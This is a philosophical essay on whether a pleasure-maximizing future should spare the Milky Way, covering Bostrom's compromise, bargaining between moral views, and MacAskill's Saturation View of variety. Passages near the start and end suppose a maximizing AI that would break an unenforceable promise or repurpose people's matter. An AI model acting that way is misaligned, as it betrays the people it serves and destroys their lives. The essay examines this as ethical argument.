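A strict maximizer that already controls the universe has no reason to spare the Milky Way, or Pearce's island of minds living on gradients of bliss. But a hedonist who still needs other people's support may have a reason to spare the galaxy. Bostrom argues that if the morally best proposal has no chance of success, it may be morally better to promote one that is nearly as good and more likely to succeed.

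Expected value strongly favors Bostrom's proposal. Suppose a plan to convert every galaxy has a 50% chance of success. Exempting the Milky Way reduces the value of success by one part in 10¹¹, so the exemption is worth making if it raises the chance to 50.000000001%. Most people don't want to die, so offering to spare them should reduce opposition enough to raise the chance by much more than that.

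The hedonist no longer has a reason to keep the promise once nobody can enforce it, because breaking it would gain another galaxy of bliss. The exemption would therefore have to be part of the AI's goals from the beginning. Such an AI would not strictly maximize pleasure, but a hedonist could still have good reason to build it.

### If hedonism is false

For someone who rejects hedonism, the preserve may be far too small. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a future full of "happiness machines", which feel bliss but have no meaningful autonomy or growth. If knowledge and friendship are good in themselves, such a future might lose almost everything of value, and Bostrom's compromise protects against that loss in only one galaxy. But a future of rich and varied lives might lose just as much value if only conscious experience matters.

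How much is lost depends on how value grows with resources. If flourishing civilizations are what matters, and twice as many are always twice as good, then according to Moorhouse and MacAskill an ideal society throughout the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of what was possible. Keeping one galaxy would preserve most of the possible value only if value has an upper limit that a single galaxy can nearly reach. Many people's hopes for themselves and their descendants may be limited in this way, since someone who already has a galaxy to live in has little personal use for another.

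There is some reason to favour bounded views. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a guaranteed utopia of a hundred billion happy, free people living in our solar system at any one time with a gamble that has a 0.001% chance of a nearly perfect universe and a 99.999% chance of extinction. On a linear view, the gamble is better, a conclusion many people will find fanatical.

However, a bounded view can imply that one galaxy is enough only if the ceiling applies to the difference humanity makes, regardless of what exists elsewhere. If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, humanity's contribution is probably tiny compared with everything that exists, and the value curve is almost straight over such a short stretch. Each galaxy would then add about as much value as the last, and a bounded view would behave like a linear one. Moorhouse and MacAskill think views that put the ceiling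 on humanity's difference have serious problems. The Saturation View reaches a ceiling differently, through the value of variety.

The compromise also assumes that critics of hedonism consider hedonium merely worthless. Some may think it is bad for the universe to contain so much of it. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that widespread settlement of other star systems might itself be a catastrophe from certain environmentalist perspectives. People with such views would object to what happened in the other galaxies even if their own was perfect.

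### Dividing the universe between two views

Bostrom's compromise is between morality and people's own interests, but rival moral views could divide the universe in the same way. One commenter in *Superintelligence 24* liked the idea because dividing the galaxies would avoid staking everything on one answer. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a companion essay to *No Easy Eutopia*, describes a society in which most people want a common-sense utopia and a smaller group are total utilitarians. The majority turns the Milky Way into its utopia, and the utilitarians take all the other accessible galaxies. Each group gets a future close to the best it could have hoped for.

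The following numbers are an invented illustration and come from neither essay. A hedonist's view is linear, so the value of the hedonist's share is simply the size of that share. The rival view is bounded, and values a share x of all galaxies at

x / (x + 0.000001).

This formula approaches a ceiling of 1 as x grows. The last column shows what happens if the rival view is linear too.

| Share given to the rival view | Hedonist's result | Rival's result if bounded | Rival's result if linear |
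|---|---|---|---|
| One galaxy in 10¹¹ | 99.999999999% | 0.001% | 0.000000001% |
| One millionth | 99.9999% | 50% | 0.0001% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 99% | 99.99% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9998% | 50% |

Giving the bounded view 1% of the galaxies takes very little from the hedonist and brings that view almost to its ceiling. Bostrom's single galaxy is far too little for this view, which would need 100,000 of a hundred billion galaxies to get halfway to its ceiling. For one galaxy to bring it 99% of the way, the constant in the formula would have to be about ten million times smaller. Whether a compromise works therefore depends on both whether there is a ceiling and how low it is.

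If both views are linear, the percentages of the possible value achieved on each always add up to 100, however the galaxies are divided. With an even split, half of the possible value is lost whichever view is right. Some people would prefer that certainty to the risk of losing everything, but if each view has a 50% chance of being right and the best outcome matters equally on both, every division has the same expected value.

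People with two different linear views could do better than splitting resources evenly if some use of resources was valuable on both views. Forethought gives the example of hedonists who care only about bliss and others who care mainly about wisdom, and who might agree to create beings with plenty of both. If such beings were 70% as good as the ideal on each view, both groups would prefer them to an even split. Forethought doubts that this will happen often between linear views, because the best use of resources on each is likely to be very specific. Hedonium is a good example, since it leaves out any memory or understanding that bliss does not require.

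Forethought points out that two classical utilitarians may disagree about which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. Each might then regard the other's hedonium as mostly a waste of matter, and they would have less to gain from trading with each other than with someone who wanted only the Milky Way.

### One person who is unsure

The same formula applies to a single person who doesn't know which view is right. Suppose they give hedonism and the bounded view a 50% chance each, and treat the best outcome as equally important on both. The best division gives the bounded view just under 0.1% of the galaxies, and the outcome is then about 99.9% of the maximum on each view. Even someone who was 99% sure of hedonism would set aside about 0.01% for the bounded view, or ten million of a hundred billion galaxies.

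These results depend on treating the two maximums as equally important. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that such comparisons between moral views are partly arbitrary, and they compare several methods. On the methods they find most plausible, the difference between extinction and the best possible future is larger for an unbounded view than for a bounded one. If the hedonist's maximum mattered a million times as much, someone who thought the two views equally likely would give the bounded view nothing. Uncertainty about hedonism is therefore a weaker reason to keep the Milky Way than these results suggest.

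### What a bargain needs

When different people hold the two views, each side needs something to bargain with. Forethought identifies concentrated power as one of the main obstacles to such a bargain, because a small ruling group is less likely to include anyone who holds the correct view. Majority rule is also risky, because a majority could ban something that it did not especially value but a minority valued highly, and hedonium would be an obvious target.

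The timing of a bargain could matter as much as power. Most people today would be delighted with a small fraction of a galaxy, so hedonists could offer them everything they want while giving up almost nothing. But as people become richer, Forethought expects them to spend more on whatever they do not tire of, which need not be anything moral. Someone might want more and more blissful copies of themselves, or collect galaxies for the sake of owning them. A bargain made after that change would be between people with linear views, who would have much less to offer each other.

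The two sides also need a way to hold each other to the agreement, because a hedonist might not keep a promise once the opposition has lost its power. Forethought suggests that superintelligence could make iron-clad contracts possible. The terms might have to cover what each side may do in its own territory. The commenter who wanted to divide the galaxies described a moral system that values noble struggle and creates more suffering than happiness. A negative utilitarian would object to that suffering no matter how far away it happened.

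Threats are a more serious problem. A group that cared nothing about pain could threaten to create vast amounts of it unless hedonists gave up some of their galaxies. The hedonists would lose resources if they gave in, and might lose far more if they refused. If 99% of all resources went to hedonium and 1% to carrying out such a threat, and each unit spent on pain did 100 times as much harm as a unit spent on hedonium did good, the pain would slightly outweigh all the pleasure. Forethought is not sure that any legal system could reliably prevent such threats and remain acceptable to everyone.

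Even a bargain that meets all these conditions would not show which view is correct. According to Forethought, the outcome depends heavily on each party's power and on what would happen if they failed to agree. Giving everyone what they want is also different from combining their best guesses about what is right. Two groups with the same power and the same wishes would divide the galaxies the same way whether or not hedonism was true.

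## The Saturation View and the value of variety

Many people feel that a universe of identical blissful minds would be a waste, but they can't work out from that feeling alone how much variety is worth or what they should give up for it. The philosopher William MacAskill tries to answer both questions with the Saturation View, a theory he developed with Christian Tarsney. Forethought published his draft in April 2026. MacAskill writes that he knows of no other formal theory of populations that captures the value of variety, and that he expects the draft to contain errors he hasn't noticed.

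### Why identical lives come out ahead

MacAskill compares two worlds with the same vast number of people. In Variety, everyone has a very good life and hardly any two people are alike. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety and lives the same life. He thinks Variety is better, but two principles that almost all prominent theories accept imply the opposite:

- *Pareto.* If two worlds contain the same individuals, and the first is better for someone and worse for nobody, then the first world is better.
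- *Anonymity.* If two worlds have the same number of individuals at each level of welfare, they are equally good.

A version with three people shows how the proof works.

1. The people in Variety have welfare levels of 8, 9 and 10.
2. Raise the first two to 10 and leave everything else about their lives as different as before. By Pareto, the new world is better than Variety.
3. Homogeneity contains three copies of the best life, so it also has three people at level 10. By Anonymity, it is exactly as good as the world in step 2.
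4. So Homogeneity is better than Variety.

The same steps work for any number of people. Forethought's shorter version points out that Homogeneity is better even on egalitarian views, because everyone in it is equally well off. MacAskill calls this the monoculture problem. Avoiding it requires counting something besides the number of individuals at each level of welfare.

A commenter on Forethought's newsletter denied that the copies would be as well off as the original. The best-off person in Variety has friends who are unlike them, and those friends don't exist in Homogeneity. The copies must therefore be deceived about their relationships or live among duplicates of themselves, and either would make their lives worse on many theories of welfare. This is a good reply if real friendship is part of welfare, but not if hedonism is true, because a deceived copy can feel just as much pleasure.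 An optimizer that valued friendship could also copy whole communities, though a commenter on MacAskill's Substack replies to critics found endless copies of an improved Earth much less troubling than endless copies of one person.

### Plenitude and a thousand Virgils

The idea that a good world contains many kinds of things is old. MacAskill traces it to the principle of plenitude, which holds that a perfectly good and all-powerful God would create many forms of worthwhile life and not only the best one. He finds versions of it in Plato, Plotinus and Leibniz. Thomas Aquinas similarly said that an angel is better than a stone, but that it doesn't follow that two angels are better than one angel and one stone.

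In section 124 of his *Theodicy* (1710), Leibniz argued that wisdom requires variety, and that multiplying a single thing, however noble, would be a kind of poverty. One of his examples is a library with a thousand well-bound copies of Virgil.

The thousandth Virgil is useless because its owner can read only one at a time and they all contain the same poems. A blissful mind is different because its pleasure is good for the mind itself, whether or not it is useful to anyone else. The theological version also involves a creator with unlimited resources, who can add stones without having fewer angels. An optimizer with a fixed amount of matter gives up some pleasure whenever it makes a less efficient kind of mind. These older arguments make the preference for variety look less eccentric, but they don't show that variety is worth the lost pleasure.

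### Four arguments for variety

Forethought's draft gives four arguments that variety is good in itself. In one, the reader imagines a moment of love or insight so wonderful that they would give up years of ordinary happiness to experience it. Another moment is very slightly better and takes the same resources, so it recurs almost endlessly across the universe and the first never happens. MacAskill considers this a tremendous loss.

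He also argues from the case of a single life. He thinks that most people, given an extraordinarily long life, would choose many different wonderful experiences over one repeated experience, even if they were guaranteed never to feel bored. He then appeals to an approach to impartiality used by the philosophers C. I. Lewis and R. M. Hare, in which you judge an outcome by imagining that you will live through every life in it. If you would want variety within your own life, you should also want it across all these lives.

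MacAskill also compares experiences with achievements and works of art. The first expedition to reach the South Pole achieved more than the thousandth, and Michelangelo's *David* has more value than its replicas. If being the first of its kind adds value to a statue, it might also add value to an experience. JKM, a commenter on Forethought's EA Forum announcement, was not persuaded. JKM sees no reason to care that a polar bear walks a route no bear has walked before if the novelty makes no difference to the bear's welfare.

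The fourth argument is that valuing variety helps with other problems in population ethics, including the Repugnant Conclusion. As JKM noted, this is a reason to adopt the whole theory more than a reason to think variety is good.

A simpler explanation is that variety is useful. A varied society learns more and is less likely to stake everything on a mistake about what matters. MacAskill accepts both points but finds Homogeneity worse even after allowing for them. Paolo Lammens, another commenter on the announcement, thinks such judgments count variety twice, because if people enjoy novelty, their welfare already includes that enjoyment. The example rules out boredom, but Lammens doubts that anyone can really imagine a life in which repetition never becomes dull, because no one has lived one.

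One way to test the usefulness explanation is to imagine a civilization's last hour. It has learned everything it wants to know and has enough energy left for a million blissful experiences, which would be equally pleasant whether they were all alike or all different. Variety can no longer help anyone learn or hedge. People who still prefer the varied experiences cannot be doing so because variety is useful to them now. But their preference could be a habit from a world where variety was useful, so hedonists' evolutionary explanation of boredom is hard to rule out.

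The argument from a single life is also open to doubt when the person can't remember earlier repetitions. In *The Saturation View some responses*, a discussion on LessWrong, one commenter imagines choosing between an amazing experience and a slightly less amazing one, with no memory of having had either before. The commenter would take the better one. I find this choice less obvious for a whole life than for the next hour, but it suggests that some of the appeal of variety comes from expecting to remember it.

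### How the theory counts

The Saturation View applies to anything that can have a level of welfare, such as a life or an experience. MacAskill leans towards applying it to experiences. Each experience belongs to a type, which covers features such as whether it is joy or awe, how complex it is and what it is about, but not its level of welfare. The types form a landscape in which similar types lie close together.

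Forethought's draft compares this landscape to a colour wheel under an array of tiny lights. Each good experience sends current to the light above its point on the wheel and to the lights nearby, and better experiences send more. The wheel brightens quickly at first, but additional current makes less and less difference, and no part of the wheel can get brighter than a fixed limit. The best world is the one that lights the wheel most fully.

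In the formal version, the intensity at a point s is the sum of the welfare of all good experiences near it, with less weight for those further away:

I(s) = Σ uᵢ × κ(dᵢ / Rᵢ).

Here uᵢ is the welfare of experience i, dᵢ is its distance from s, and Rᵢ is its reach, the distance at which its influence ends. The weight κ falls from 1 at a distance of zero to 0 at the edge of the reach. A function φ then converts intensity into illumination. It rises from 0 towards 1 and is concave, meaning that equal increases in intensity add less and less. Bad experiences have their own intensity and illumination, and the value of the world is

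V = ∫ C(s) φ(I⁺(s)) ds − ∫ C(s) φ(I⁻(s)) ds,

where I⁺ and I⁻ are the good and bad intensities and C(s) is the most value that each part of the landscape can hold. The total of C is finite, so there is a limit to how good a world can be.

On the Saturation View, a second copy of a blissful experience adds almost as much value as the first, and the returns fall only when there are very many copies. This differs from the idea that identical experiences merge into one. An optimizer can't avoid the falling returns by making trivial changes, such as giving each copy a different background colour, because the view treats near-copies as almost the same experience. Such changes would work if only exact copies lost their value.

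### A model with nine kinds of experience

MacAskill illustrates the theory with a landscape of nine types in a three-by-three grid. The eight outer cells contain experiences that are clearly good or clearly bad. The central cell contains only experiences with welfare very close to zero. Each outer experience divides its welfare equally among its own cell and all the cells that touch it, including diagonally. An experience in a corner reaches four cells, and one in the middle of a side reaches six. Experiences in the central cell reach only that cell. The illumination of a cell with intensity x is

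φ(x) = x / (x + 1).

Suppose a world contains experiences of welfare 3 and 5 in a red corner cell, one of welfare 6 in the purple side cell next to it, and one of welfare −4 in a turquoise corner cell. The red experiences total 8, so they add an intensity of 2 to each of four cells, while the purple one adds 1 to each of six. Four cells therefore have an intensity of 3 and an illumination of 0.75, and two have an intensity of 1 and an illumination of 0.5, for a total illumination of 4. The bad experience adds a negative intensity of 1 to each of four cells, which subtracts 2 and leaves the world with a value of 2.

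If a monoculture puts a total welfare of W into a single side cell, six cells each receive W/6. The value is then 6W / (W + 6), which never reaches 6 however large W becomes. A varied world's welfare can reach all nine cells, so its value can approach 9. The next table compares the two worlds, with the varied world's welfare divided equally among the eight outer types. In the last column, the varied world has 10% less welfare, as a rough allowance for kinds of experience that take more resources.

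| Total welfare in the monoculture | Value of the monoculture | Varied world, same welfare | Varied world, 10% less welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 3.75 | 4.58 | 4.35 |
| 100 | 5.66 | 8.18 | 8.09 |
| 1,000 | 5.96 | 8.91 | 8.90 |

When there is little welfare of any kind, efficiency matters more than variety, so the monoculture scores higher than the varied world, which has 10% less welfare. With more welfare, the varied world scores higher. A varied world with a total welfare of 20 scores 6.04, more than any monoculture can reach, even one with a trillion times as much pleasure. Someone who dislikes hedonium may welcome that result, but a hedonist will see choosing the varied world as a trillionfold loss of what matters.

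The theory keeps weaker forms of both principles used in the proof. If the types of experience everyone has stay the same, making someone better off always makes the world better. And two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of experiences of each type at each welfare level.

### Blocking the Repugnant Conclusion

The philosopher Derek Parfit stated the Repugnant Conclusion in 1984. The Uehiro Oxford Institute describes it as the claim that, for any population of at least ten billion excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living would be better. Parfit also found an argument for it that doesn't assume the total view.

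Start with world A, where 10 billion people have welfare 100.

1. Raise these people to 101 and add 9,990 billion others at 0.1. This benefits everyone in A and adds lives that are worth living, so it seems no worse than A.
2. The average is now about 0.2. Replace this world with one where the same 10,000 billion people all have 0.21. Average welfare is higher and everyone is equal, so this world, Z, seems better.
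3. Z is therefore better than A, although every life in it is barely worth living.

MacAskill thinks both steps go wrong by ignoring variety. He accepts the first step if the people in A keep their types of experience. He would also accept the second if all the types could stay the same, but they can't. A moment of creative insight or of awe at something sublime is never barely good, so a world with only faint pleasures has to leave such moments out and loses variety as well as intensity. He suggests this may partly explain our reaction to Parfit's muzak and potatoes, which make for a very uniform life.

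In the nine-cell model, barely good experiences add value only in the central cell, so a world containing only them is always worth less than 1. A single experience with welfare 2 in a side cell is worth 1.5, which is more than any number of faint pleasures. In the full theory, though, MacAskill would expect a much larger landscape, and one experience would fill very little of it.

This solution assumes what Forethought's draft calls low-welfare confinement, which means that barely good experiences cannot produce as much value as better ones can, no matter how many there are or how they are arranged. That would be true if barely good experiences occupied a small or less valuable part of the landscape, or if each had a tiny reach and something limited how widely they could spread.

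MacAskill gives two reasons for assuming that barely good experiences are less varied than better ones. First, the landscape is a tool for expressing our moral judgments, so our repugnance at the Repugnant Conclusion is a reason to draw the landscape this way. Second, he argues that barely good experiences really are less varied, because the range of welfare levels just above zero is tiny compared with the range above it. Some experiences, such as orgasm, also have no barely good version, and he can think of few that have only barely good versions.

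Lammens calls the assumption wishful thinking and finds it just as plausible that barely good lives come in more forms than excellent ones. I think the argument from the range of welfare levels is weak. Welfare is not part of an experience's type, so a narrow range of welfare could still contain a huge range of types. The argument that insight and awe can't be faint is better, but it covers only some kinds of experience. A commenter in *The Saturation View some responses* observed that the Repugnant Conclusion would return if every type had a barely good version.

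Even if the assumption is correct, a life can be barely worth living because great joys and great miseries almost cancel out, and there is no limit to how varied such lives can be. MacAskill accepts that a large enough population of them could be better than world A if the theory counts experiences, and he doesn't find this repugnant. A commenter on Forethought's announcement argued that the theory then also implies the Very Repugnant Conclusion, a worse result in which the world ranked as better also contains any amount of terrible suffering. The problem is greatest when the joys are varied and the miseries are all alike, because the joys then add value across the whole landscape of possible experiences, while the miseries reduce it in only a small part.

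The same ceiling prevents what philosophers call fanaticism, in which a tiny chance of something enormous outweighs a guaranteed good. Suppose someone can repeatedly accept a 0.1% risk of losing everything in exchange for ten times as much welfare. Each trade looks sensible on the total view, but after 50,000 trades the chance of having anything left is about 2 in 10²². The Saturation View gives them a reason to stop once a tenfold increase in welfare would mostly add copies of what already exists.

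### Whether variety has to benefit someone

The philosopher Elliott Thornley thinks Homogeneity is obviously better. In a comment on Forethought's newsletter, he argued that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some particular person's life worse without making anyone else's better. If ten people all live the same life at level 10, and nine of them are given different lives at 9.9 to create variety, those nine are worse off and nobody notices the variety. Thornley quotes Bostrom's remark in *Deep Utopia* that the question is how good a utopia is to live in, not how interesting it is to look at.

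In his replies to critics, MacAskill says that his claim is about the pattern of value in the world, not about anyone's welfare, and that Thornley's principle would also rule out any value in art, knowledge or nature beyond their effects on welfare. This is a serious objection to the principle for people who believe in such values, but not for hedonists, who already reject them.

His other reply returns to the single life. If you choose a varied life over your best moment repeated forever, some of your future moments will be less pleasant than they could have been, but you would justify this by saying that your life as a whole is better. Utilitarians already give little importance to the boundaries between people, so MacAskill thinks they could treat everyone as part of one collective life and give the nine the same justification.

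But someone who lives a varied life experiences all of it, whereas nobody experiences all the lives in Variety. Chappell's version of utilitarianism, on which we should care about each person's welfare for that person's sake, is also hard to reconcile with the idea of one collective life. Another newsletter commenter made this objection, saying that on the Saturation View people's welfare matters for the sake of a more diverse collection of pleasures in the world.

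A critic of the view offers a cleaner example, in which nobody loses anything. Two beings live in sealed rooms and will never learn of each other. In one world, the first being gets a foot massage and the second eats a wonderful meal. In the other, both eat identical wonderful meals. All the experiences are equally good, so neither being has a reason to prefer either world, yet the Saturation View ranks the more varied world higher. The critic says that only an imaginary observer who can see into both rooms could care about the difference, and calls this observer a "reified referent", a fictional party whose wishes we count as if it existed.

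The total view also depends on something nobody experiences, the sum of everybody's pleasure. The critic answers that adding up pleasures only counts what individuals feel, while the Saturation View adds a preference that none of them has. But adding is also a choice about how to combine what they feel, and the individuals don't make that choice either. I think the example shows that variety can't be good for the two beings, but not that a world can be better only if it is better for someone, which is what the critic needs to show. The example also overstates what the theory implies for two people, because the difference in value between two good meals and one meal with a massage would be vanishingly small.

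### Lives that count for little

In the nine-cell model, a life of welfare 6 in a side cell adds 3 units of value to an empty world. If the cell already contains a total welfare of 1,000, the same life adds about 0.0002, although the person living it would notice no difference.

This happens because the view is not separable. A theory is separable if people who are unaffected by a choice, and who exist whatever we choose, make no difference to which option is best. The total view is separable. Without separability, the value of having a child today might depend on how many ancient Egyptians lived similar lives. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (Tarsney, Geruso and Spears 2023) raises a broader form of this objection to a different theory, which adds up the average welfare of each generation. Tarsney and Thomas (2024) write that separability seems crucial to deciding how much the long-term survival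 of civilization matters compared with the welfare of people alive now.

MacAskill replies that anyone who values variety must give up separability, since a world is varied only if its lives differ from one another. He also limits the damage with two further assumptions. Each experience reaches only a tiny part of the landscape, so lives that are unlike ours have no effect on the value of ours. And φ stays almost straight until there are enormous numbers of similar experiences. One function he suggests is

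φ(x) = x / (1 + x¹⁰)^(1/10).

At an intensity of 0.5 this gives 0.49995, so a region halfway to its limit has lost almost nothing. The theory would agree closely with the total view in any world we are likely to know, much as Newton's physics agrees with Einstein's at ordinary speeds. MacAskill finds it natural to think that if trillions of exact copies of an Egyptian society had already existed, making something new would be better than making another copy.

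Tobias Häberli, commenting on Forethought's announcement, doesn't think this is enough. He argues that people reject the total view because of what it implies about unimaginably large populations, so it is fair to judge the Saturation View by the same kind of case. The Saturation View implies that if enough similar people existed elsewhere, another deep and happy life would add almost nothing. It also implies that we can't know how much our own lives count, since we can't know whether distant aliens have experiences like ours.

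A newsletter commenter made a similar point about M&Ms. If nobody had ever tasted anything like one, giving one person a single M&M could be better than giving bliss to any number of people, provided enough others had already felt the same bliss. On the curve in the nine-cell model, a pleasure of 0.005 in a completely dark cell adds about 0.005 units of value, more than twenty times as much as the life of welfare 6 adds in the crowded cell. Low-welfare confinement limits how much faint pleasures can add in total, but it doesn't stop one from adding more than a much better life in a crowded cell.

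The problem is sharpest in an infinite universe, where every kind of experience may already exist infinitely many times. Value would then already be at its maximum, and nothing anyone did could make the world better. MacAskill admits that we may well live in such a universe. He leans towards measuring intensity with hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers to include infinitely small ones, so that one more happy life would still add an infinitely small amount. This makes it possible to rank options, which may be all that anyone needs for choosing between them. But saving a life and curing a headache would both make only an infinitely small difference, which is hard to accept as a description of how much they matter.

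MacAskill counts experiences rather than whole lives partly because counting lives would unfairly favour helping people with unusual lives over people with ordinary ones, even if the ordinary people were worse off and would benefit more. Counting experiences reduces this unfairness but doesn't remove it, since a rare experience can still add more value than a common one.

### Varied and uniform suffering

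The hedonists' example of a universe of identical agony is a hard case for the Saturation View too, and MacAskill regards highly negative worlds as the strongest argument against the view. He asks whether a hell with many different tortures would be worse than one where everybody suffers exact copies of the worst torture. He is inclined to think so, but his intuition is less clear than it is for good lives.

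If suffering saturates in the same way as happiness, the figures in the earlier table apply with a minus sign. A hell with 100 units of identical suffering scores −5.66, and one with 90 units spread over eight kinds scores −8.09. The theory would therefore rank the first hell as better, even though it contains more suffering. JKM, who wants only to reduce suffering, whatever its form, would reject that ranking.

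Saturation also makes additional suffering count for less. Once a cell contains 1,000 units of some kind of agony, another torture of 6 units subtracts only about 0.0002 from the value of the world, so adding that torture along with one small new pleasure would make the world better. In *The Saturation View some responses*, a commenter inferred that the suffering of farm animals might count for less than people assume because so many animals suffer in similar ways. That would follow only if there were enough of them for φ to stop being roughly linear. MacAskill's example of a suitable threshold is trillions of trillions of trillions of copies, far more than the number of animals on farms.

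The alternative is to let suffering add up without limit while happiness has a ceiling. This gives the torture victim's suffering full weight, but it brings fanaticism back, because a tiny risk of enough suffering outweighs an almost certain utopia. Enough lives that are only slightly bad would also be worse than any amount of extreme agony together with any number of blissful lives.

MacAskill argues that every theory with a limit on how bad things can get has a version of the cheap suffering problem. Suppose you think the universe is equally likely to be otherwise empty or to already contain vast suffering. A policy would create one barely good life in the first case and a trillion lives of suffering in the second. If the suffering in the second case is already close enough to the limit, the policy has a positive expected value. So people who want to avoid both fanaticism and cheap suffering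 would have to stop maximizing expected value.

Another version of the theory has many types of good experience but only one type of bad experience. The varied hell and the uniform hell would then be equally bad if they contained the same total suffering, so uniform torture would no longer be ranked as better. But additional suffering would still matter less and less as the total grew, since all suffering would count towards the same limit.

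### A theory made to fit

Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects to the whole approach. MacAskill says we can treat types, distances and reach "just as mathematical structures that generate the axiology we want", and the essay replies that a theory adjusted to fit its author's intuitions will naturally deliver the results he wants. It draws on Wilhelm von Humboldt and John Stuart Mill to argue that variety matters because people need it to develop and to discover which lives are worth living. On this view, no theorist can map those lives in advance, because doing so would require the experience of people who have not lived yet.

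Fitting a theory to judgments about cases is ordinary practice in ethics, and hedonists who accept the Repugnant Conclusion also have to decide which of their intuitions to keep. But MacAskill did build the theory so that Variety would beat Homogeneity, so it can't be independent evidence that hedonium would be a waste. It does show that someone can hold that belief consistently, and it shows what else they may have to believe. Cosmos Institute's own account also has a gap. If variety is valuable only because it helps people discover how to live, it is unclear why a civilization that had finished discovering this should not copy the best life it found.

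The shape of φ also needs a reason. A newsletter commenter asked why value should have a ceiling, when a logarithm would also give diminishing returns but keep rising forever. A logarithm would still make variety better than copies when resources are fixed, but it would not block the Repugnant Conclusion, because enough faint pleasures would outweigh any world of excellent lives. So a person could accept MacAskill's case for variety without his ceiling, though they would lose most of the theory's other advantages.

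The view's implications also depend on how broadly types are defined, which the theory does not settle. One reader imagined a master of all trades, whose superb life combined love, sport, scholarship and art, and asked how bad it would be to copy that life everywhere. The copies would cover most of what is worth having if types are broad, but if they are narrow, the universe would also have to include the monk who paints only one kind of picture, and endless others like him. The reader suspected that this would be collecting combinations for their own sake.

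### A future varied only in human ways

People who recoil from hedonium usually imagine human civilization as the alternative. But MacAskill points out in his replies to critics that, on the Saturation View, a future containing only lives of utter joy, all of them different, could still achieve just a small fraction of the possible value if those lives were all human or inspired by humans. The rest would have to come from AI minds and alien forms of life. If human kinds of experience made up 1% of the possible value, even the most varied human future could achieve no more than 1%.

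Bostrom's compromise would do badly by this standard. The Milky Way would cover part of the range of human minds, and a hundred billion galaxies of hedonium would cover one tiny part of the range of possible minds. An optimizer following the Saturation View would spread those galaxies over many more kinds of mind, though perhaps not most of them. If each galaxy can hold 10⁴⁵ minds, as in Häggström's example, and it takes 10³⁶ similar minds to bring one type halfway to its limit, a hundred billion galaxies could bring 10²⁰ types halfway. MacAskill guesses that a nearly perfect world would need at least trillions of trillions (10²⁴) of different forms of life or experience, and 10²⁰ is about 0.01% of that minimum. Even so, hedonium would achieve less than a billionth of a billionth of the value of this mixture.

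Such an optimizer would have a reason to include human experiences somewhere in the universe, but no reason to keep the particular people who have them now. It could use their matter to produce the same kinds of experience more efficiently.

Even without an optimizer, people might end up in a monoculture by choice. MacAskill suggests that if everyone in a rich future looked for the best life for themselves, they might all settle on the same one. The world would then contain little variety, even though each person had chosen well. He compares variety to a public good, which everyone may want but nobody has enough reason to provide alone. If people valued variety, they could agree to live in very different ways, though some would have to accept a life slightly less good than the best available.
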